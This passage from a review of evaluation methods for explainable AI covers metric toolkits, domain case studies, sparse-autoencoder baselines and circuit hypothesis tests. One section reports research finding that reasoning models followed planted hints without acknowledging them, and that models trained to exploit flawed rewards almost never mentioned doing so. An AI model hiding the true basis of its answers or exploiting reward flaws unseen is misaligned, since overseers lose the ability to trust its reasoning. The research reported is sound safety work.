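Three open-source libraries automate much of the testing. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) presents the broadest, which has more than 30 metrics. The user supplies a model, some inputs and either finished explanations or a function that produces them.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) has fewer metrics, eleven, but includes more of the other materials needed for a test: six explanation methods, a baseline that assigns importance at random, 16 trained models, and seven real datasets on subjects such as credit, criminal justice and heart disease. Captum is mainly a library for producing explanations, but it also includes the metrics infidelity and max-sensitivity.

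Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, found 17 toolkits with at least one metric for explanations, and sorted their 86 metrics by the Co-12 list. Quantus covered six of the twelve properties, more than any other toolkit, while eight toolkits covered only one. Their classification gives this coverage:

| Co-12 property | Quantus | OpenXAI | Captum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Yes | Yes | No |
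| Completeness | Yes | No | No |
| Consistency (repeatability) | No | No | No |
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contrastivity | Yes | No | No |
| Compactness | Yes | No | No |
| Coherence | Yes | Yes | No |

No toolkit had a metric for the other five: covariate complexity, composition, confidence, context and controllability. Le and colleagues think the last three may need user studies.

Some entries are debatable. Le and colleagues classify infidelity as a test of continuity, so Captum is listed without a test of correctness, whereas *Quantus* classifies the same metric as a test of faithfulness. Quantus's "Consistency" metric measures prediction consistency, so it doesn't count as a test of repeatability. Quantus also includes the constant-shift test, which compares two networks that do the same job on shifted inputs. Le and colleagues classify this as a test of continuity too, but counting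 it as a test of repeatability would give Quantus a seventh property.

The figure of six has probably not changed since, and Schiller and colleagues still gave it in 2026. Quantus now has more than 35 metrics, according to the project description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *quantus*. But the additions listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus* include measures of relative stability and two variants of the weight test, which belong to properties that Quantus already covered. Version 0.6.0, which pepy.tech's *quantus* dates to July 2025, mainly made existing metrics faster and added initial support for text classifiers.

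Two toolkits can return very different numbers for what is nominally the same metric. Le and colleagues computed the infidelity of three explanations of one handwritten digit, using the default settings of each program:

| Software | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |
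| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |

All four programs rank the methods in the same order, though a test on a single digit is weak evidence that they usually would. A threshold doesn't carry over from one program to another, since with a pass mark of 5, two methods pass under the original code and none passes under Captum. Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the changes each program makes to the input by default. According to Captum's *Metrics*, the user has to supply the function that makes the changes, and the software averages over only ten of them by default. A report of an infidelity score therefore needs to name the software, its version and the kind of change made to the input.

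The toolkits also leave parts of the test to the user. Quantus comes with no datasets, as Lee, Emami and colleagues point out in *XAI-Units*, so the evaluator must choose the cases as well as the threshold. The Quantus developers warn that the metrics' original authors have not verified the toolkit's implementations, and that a metric may not measure what its author claims.

OpenXAI supplies test cases, including artificial data designed so that a model can't learn to rely on "food" when the intended rule uses "delicious". Agarwal and colleagues generate each feature independently, so no feature can stand in for another. They arrange the data in well-separated clusters and choose which features decide the answer in each cluster. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the intended rule. However, features in real data are seldom independent, so these tests don't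 cover a situation in which explanations are often wrong.

*EXACT* raises the different objection that the toolkits' faithfulness and robustness metrics can reward explanations that give great importance to suppressor features. A suppressor doesn't predict the right answer by itself but helps a model remove noise from another feature. Room temperature, for example, doesn't indicate a fever, but a model could use it to correct a skin temperature reading. If the model does use it, a faithful explanation has to include it, so it seems right for the metrics to reward that explanation. The objection is stronger when a scientist wants to learn which features are signs of illness.

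### Climate science

Labe and Barnes trained a neural network to tell which decade a world map of yearly temperatures came from. They used LRP to explain the network and found that the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia mattered most. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) compared LRP with other methods on the same task, using two networks of different designs trained on simulated maps for 1920 to 2080.

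For the map of 2068, LRP and a version of SHAP agreed about parts of Australia and the Antarctic but gave some other areas opposite signs. Either heatmap alone could have passed for a finding about the climate, and nothing in the pictures shows which is the better account of the network. Bommer and colleagues therefore tested five properties with two metrics each:

| Property | What the metrics measure |
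|---|---|
| Robustness (continuity) | How much the explanation changes when the map changes slightly |
| Faithfulness | ROAD, and the correlation between attributions and the effect of masking random groups of pixels |
| Complexity | Whether a few pixels carry most of the importance |
| Localisation | How many of the highest-ranked pixels lie in a chosen region |
| Randomisation | Whether the explanation changes with the network's weights, or with the decade it is meant to explain |

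The metrics use different scales, so Bommer and colleagues converted each result into a skill score:

skill = (score − random score) / (perfect score − random score).

The random score is the score of an explanation made of random numbers. If that explanation scores 10 on a measure of instability, where 0 is perfect, a method that scores 1 has a skill of 0.9. The skill was averaged over 50 maps, drawn at random from those the network had dated correctly. Results were similar when the random sample also included maps the network had dated wrongly.

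For the simpler of the two networks, every method had a robustness skill between 0.85 and 0.93. These scores are little help in choosing a method, because they measure improvement over random numbers, which are about as unstable as an explanation can be. The methods differed more on the other properties. Integrated Gradients, LRP and input × gradient did well on faithfulness and complexity but worse on randomisation. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and two related methods showed the opposite pattern. Robustness, complexity and localisation also depended on the network's design, so a ranking from one network may not hold for another.

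A researcher who wants to know which regions contributed to a prediction therefore has a reason to prefer the first group. The second group's advantage on randomisation is less persuasive, because Binder and colleagues showed that noisy heatmaps also change a great deal when the weights are randomised.

Bommer and colleagues used the North Atlantic as the region of interest in the localisation test because Labe and Barnes had found it important. That finding came from LRP, one of the methods under test, so a high score partly measures agreement with LRP. The ten metrics don't cover repeatability, or whether climate scientists draw better conclusions from one kind of heatmap than from another.

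### Medical coding

Hospitals assign standard codes to diagnoses and procedures. A model can suggest codes from a patient's discharge summary, but the staff who check them need to see which words support each code. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) tested the plausibility of the words highlighted as evidence. They call this "plausibility evaluation", although Beckh and Rüping had also helped write the 2022 paper that invoked property testing.

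They compared the highlights with passages that professional coders had marked as evidence. The test set had 61 discharge summaries and 586 marked passages. The explanation method combined the model's attention weights, which indicate how much it draws on each part of the text, with input × gradient. Instead of one overlap score, the researchers counted five outcomes that a hospital could understand:

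- An exact match highlights the same tokens as the coder.
- A proximate match touches every marked passage, and any extra highlights lie within ten tokens.
- A partial match overlaps somewhere, but misses a passage or strays further.
- "No match" means that the highlights and the marked passages don't overlap.
- "Empty" means that nothing scored high enough to highlight.

The better of two models highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases. The study has no random baseline, but chance can't explain much of this result. The documents average about 2,000 words and the marked passages about two words, so ten words highlighted at random would include part of a given passage only about 1% of the time.

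The true rate of sensible highlights may be higher than 80%, because the coders marked only as much evidence as they needed to justify a code. If a summary mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked one mention, a highlight on another mention counts as "no match". Two of the researchers, who had only basic medical knowledge, reread the non-matches and judged that about half had the right meaning.

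Exact matches tended to be well-defined terms such as "anemia" and "hypertension", so a paper that illustrated the method with hypertension would have shown it at its best. The researchers instead used examples to investigate the counts. They found that words in capitals caused trouble because the model's software split them up, breaking "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", for example, into nine pieces. The models also sometimes highlighted a drug along with the illness it treats. A drug given after a diagnosis is not evidence for it, but the highlight may still be faithful if the model relies on the drug's name.

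The study also compared a model trained on marked evidence, which is expensive to produce, with one that was not. The second model's developers did use some marked evidence to set its threshold for highlighting. The first model had more exact matches and fewer non-matches, but the two got the same kind of match in 74% of cases. Beckh and colleagues conclude that a hospital should pay for marked evidence if it needs exact matches, and may not need to otherwise.

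The choice of cases limits how far the 80% applies to a hospital. In 212 of the 586 cases, the first model had not predicted the code at all, so coding staff would never see those explanations. The test also left out codes that the model predicted wrongly, because nobody had marked evidence for them, although a convincing highlight could do the most harm in those cases. Beckh and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report the number of such cases. They tested neither faithfulness, which earlier work on the same models had measured, nor whether the highlights help staff find mistakes.

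### Sensor data

*EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026) cites the risk of cherry-picking as a reason to avoid anecdotal evaluation, and takes most of its tests from the Co-12 review. The researchers studied models that classify heartbeats, welds and the vibrations of machine tools. Some models used the raw measurements, and others used a short sequence of codes, each standing for a pattern 25 time steps long. The researchers hoped the coded sequences would be easier to explain.

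Their faithfulness test is a deletion test that compares the damage with that from deleting parts at random. A score of 0 means that the explanation did no better than chance. These are some of the scores for welds:

| Model | Gradients | Integrated Gradients | RISE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, raw data | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, raw data | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 | -0.03 |
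| Transformer, codes | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

RISE, which hides random parts of the input and averages the results, was clearly best for the first model and near the bottom for the second. LIME ranked last for the first two models but first for the third. A method that worked well on one model could easily have been the wrong choice for another. Hahn and colleagues conclude that no combination of model and method is best everywhere.

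For the machine tools, two models had scores of almost exactly 0 with every method, which may not reflect the quality of the explanations. Hahn and colleagues measured damage by the F1 score, which combines how many cases of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. One class made up 96% of the data, so a model that always predicted it would have an average F1 of 0.49 over the two classes. Both models averaged 0.49 under random deletion. They were probably predicting the common class every time, so further deletions could not lower their F1 scores.

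Hahn and colleagues tested "implementation invariance" by training each model five times from different random starting points and checking whether the explanations agreed. LIME's explanations agreed most. This test is also flawed, because the retrained models don't compute the same function and a faithful method may have to explain them differently.

Their new metric, similar subsequence accuracy, takes the highest-ranked run of codes and finds the training series with the same run in the same position. The score is the share of those series that belong to the same class. This is close to sufficiency but uses the true class instead of the model's prediction, so it measures whether the run is a sign of the class in the data, whether or not the model uses it. Longer runs have fewer matches, so the researchers stopped at three codes. They call explanations based on codes more compact, but none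 of their four tests measures compactness. They leave asking engineers or doctors whether the explanations are useful to future work.

### Explanations of a model's uncertainty

Schiller and colleagues studied explanations of why a model is unsure. The model makes many predictions for the same input with parts of the network switched off at random, and a feature's score is the variance of its attribution across those predictions. They also included SHAP and LIME, which they expected to fail, and this is a good way to check whether a test can detect failure. Both methods should do badly because their attributions vary between runs anyway, and the calculation counts that variation as the model's uncertainty.

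On wine-quality data, the repeatability test revealed a problem with SHAP only when it compared rankings. The correlation between rankings was 0.967 for Integrated Gradients but 0.005 for SHAP, so two SHAP explanations would have had almost unrelated rankings. Cosine similarity, which compares the overall pattern of two sets of scores, was 0.979 for Integrated Gradients and 0.964 for SHAP. An evaluator who reported only cosine similarity would have called SHAP repeatable.

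SHAP also got the best score on the continuity metric, and on the deletion test it scored only slightly worse than the methods that should work. Schiller and colleagues advise using several metrics and warn against relying on those whose rankings change from one input to the next. They tested four of the Co-12 properties and a new one, conveyance, which measures whether making a feature more uncertain raises its score. They left out the other eight Co-12 properties, partly because testing some of them requires users.

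### Text classifiers

Language researchers had tested several named properties at once before Beckh, Müller and Rüping described their process. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared gradient methods, occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values on three kinds of neural network. The networks classified film reviews, tweets, and pairs of sentences in which one might follow from the other. The researchers used the term "diagnostic properties" for five things they measured:

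- agreement with words that people had marked as reasons
- faithfulness, by masking the highest-ranked words first
- whether the attributions reveal how confident the model is
- whether models that process a text alike get similar explanations of it
- whether texts that a model processes alike get similar explanations

The last two compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's internal activations, so they don't penalise an explanation for reflecting a real change in the model's processing. Gradient methods did best overall, which gave developers some reason to try them before LIME.

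A few highlighted film reviews could have shown only the first property, and only for those reviews. The study used words that people had marked instead of testing whether readers understood or used the explanations.

### Whether written reasoning mentions a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks like an explanation, but the text may leave out what actually decided the answer. Nobody knows the full list of causes, so researchers plant one. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, did this with multiple-choice questions:

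1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option. The hint might be a remark that a professor favours that option, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning on those questions acknowledges the hint.

The two prompts differ only in the hint, so the hint probably caused the switch. This is a metamorphic test of faithfulness, and unlike the test with the trigger-word model, it doesn't require training the model to respond to the planted cause.

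Chen and colleagues corrected for answers that models change at random. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 100 four-option questions, and to either of the other two options it had not first chosen on 40. Random changes account for about 20 switches per option, so the hint caused about 80 of the 100. If 24 of the 100 explanations mention the hint, the corrected rate is 24/80, or 30%.

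The average rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, two models from early 2025. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. A reader given a few of these texts would have seen detailed arguments for the chosen option and no sign that anything was missing, because the evidence of the omission is in the answer to the other prompt.

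Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to use the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time. On this evidence, developers can't rely solely on reading a model's reasoning to catch it exploiting a flaw in its training.

The test can need many questions because only those where the hint changes the model's answer count. If a hint changes 5% of answers, 60 usable cases require about 1,200 questions. The test also covers a narrow kind of unfaithfulness, since a model may mention the hint and still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. A model can also follow a hint without working through the problem, so the results may not apply to problems that it can solve only by writing out the steps.

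### Whether an untrained model scores as well

Some researchers explain a model's internal parts instead of its individual predictions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations, the numbers passing through one of its layers, as a combination of a few candidate features from a very long list. To interpret a feature, researchers often show a language model the texts that activate the feature most and ask for a description. They then test whether a language model can use the description to predict which other texts activate the feature. Accurate predictions suggest the feature has a clear meaning.

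In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores depend on anything the model has learned. As in the weight test for heatmaps, they replaced the model's weights with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on the activations of ordinary and randomised versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, and scored both sets of features in the same way. The scores were similar in many settings.

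A network with random weights still receives different numbers for different words, so some of its activations will respond mainly to a particular word. A description such as "responds to the word 'river'" is easy to write and check, but it concerns the input text and can be found without a trained model.

Showing only features with neat descriptions would have hidden this result, because the random model has such features too. The result shows that a high average score can't establish that a trained model's features reflect something learned, though it doesn't show that those features are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend using random models as a routine baseline and measuring how abstract the features are.

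In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Their scores were also close on two practical tasks: detecting a concept from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and changing the model's behaviour by editing features (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data with known features, ordinary autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9% of the features, so a developer who checked only the variation would have thought the autoencoder had worked.

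### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly carries out a particular task, such as working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Researchers usually support such a claim by showing that the circuit alone behaves much like the whole model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the claim into three properties and wrote a statistical test for each:

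- The circuit should preserve the model's behaviour. On a random input, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better.
- The behaviour should be located in the circuit. With the circuit disabled, the output of the remaining network should reveal nothing about how the full model performs.
- The circuit should contain nothing superfluous. Removing any one connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant connection that the evaluator has added.

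These are strict requirements, so Shi and colleagues also devised easier tests that compare a circuit with randomly chosen ones. They tested six circuits from earlier papers. The circuits that researchers had deliberately built into models met the strict requirements, which suggests that the tests work when the claim is true. The circuits discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. Anyone deciding whether to build on a published circuit can therefore check which parts of the claim hold.

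The null hypothesis of the first test is that the circuit preserves the behaviour, so a poor circuit can pass if the test uses few inputs. Suppose the full model does better than the circuit on 70% of inputs. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level would detect this difference only about 15% of the time with 10 inputs, but about 98% of the time with 100. In the comparison with random circuits, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is no better than a random one, so using too few inputs makes it harder for a circuit to pass.

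None of these tests checks researchers' claims about what the parts of a circuit do. A paper might correctly identify the connections a task needs but wrongly describe one of them as copying a name.
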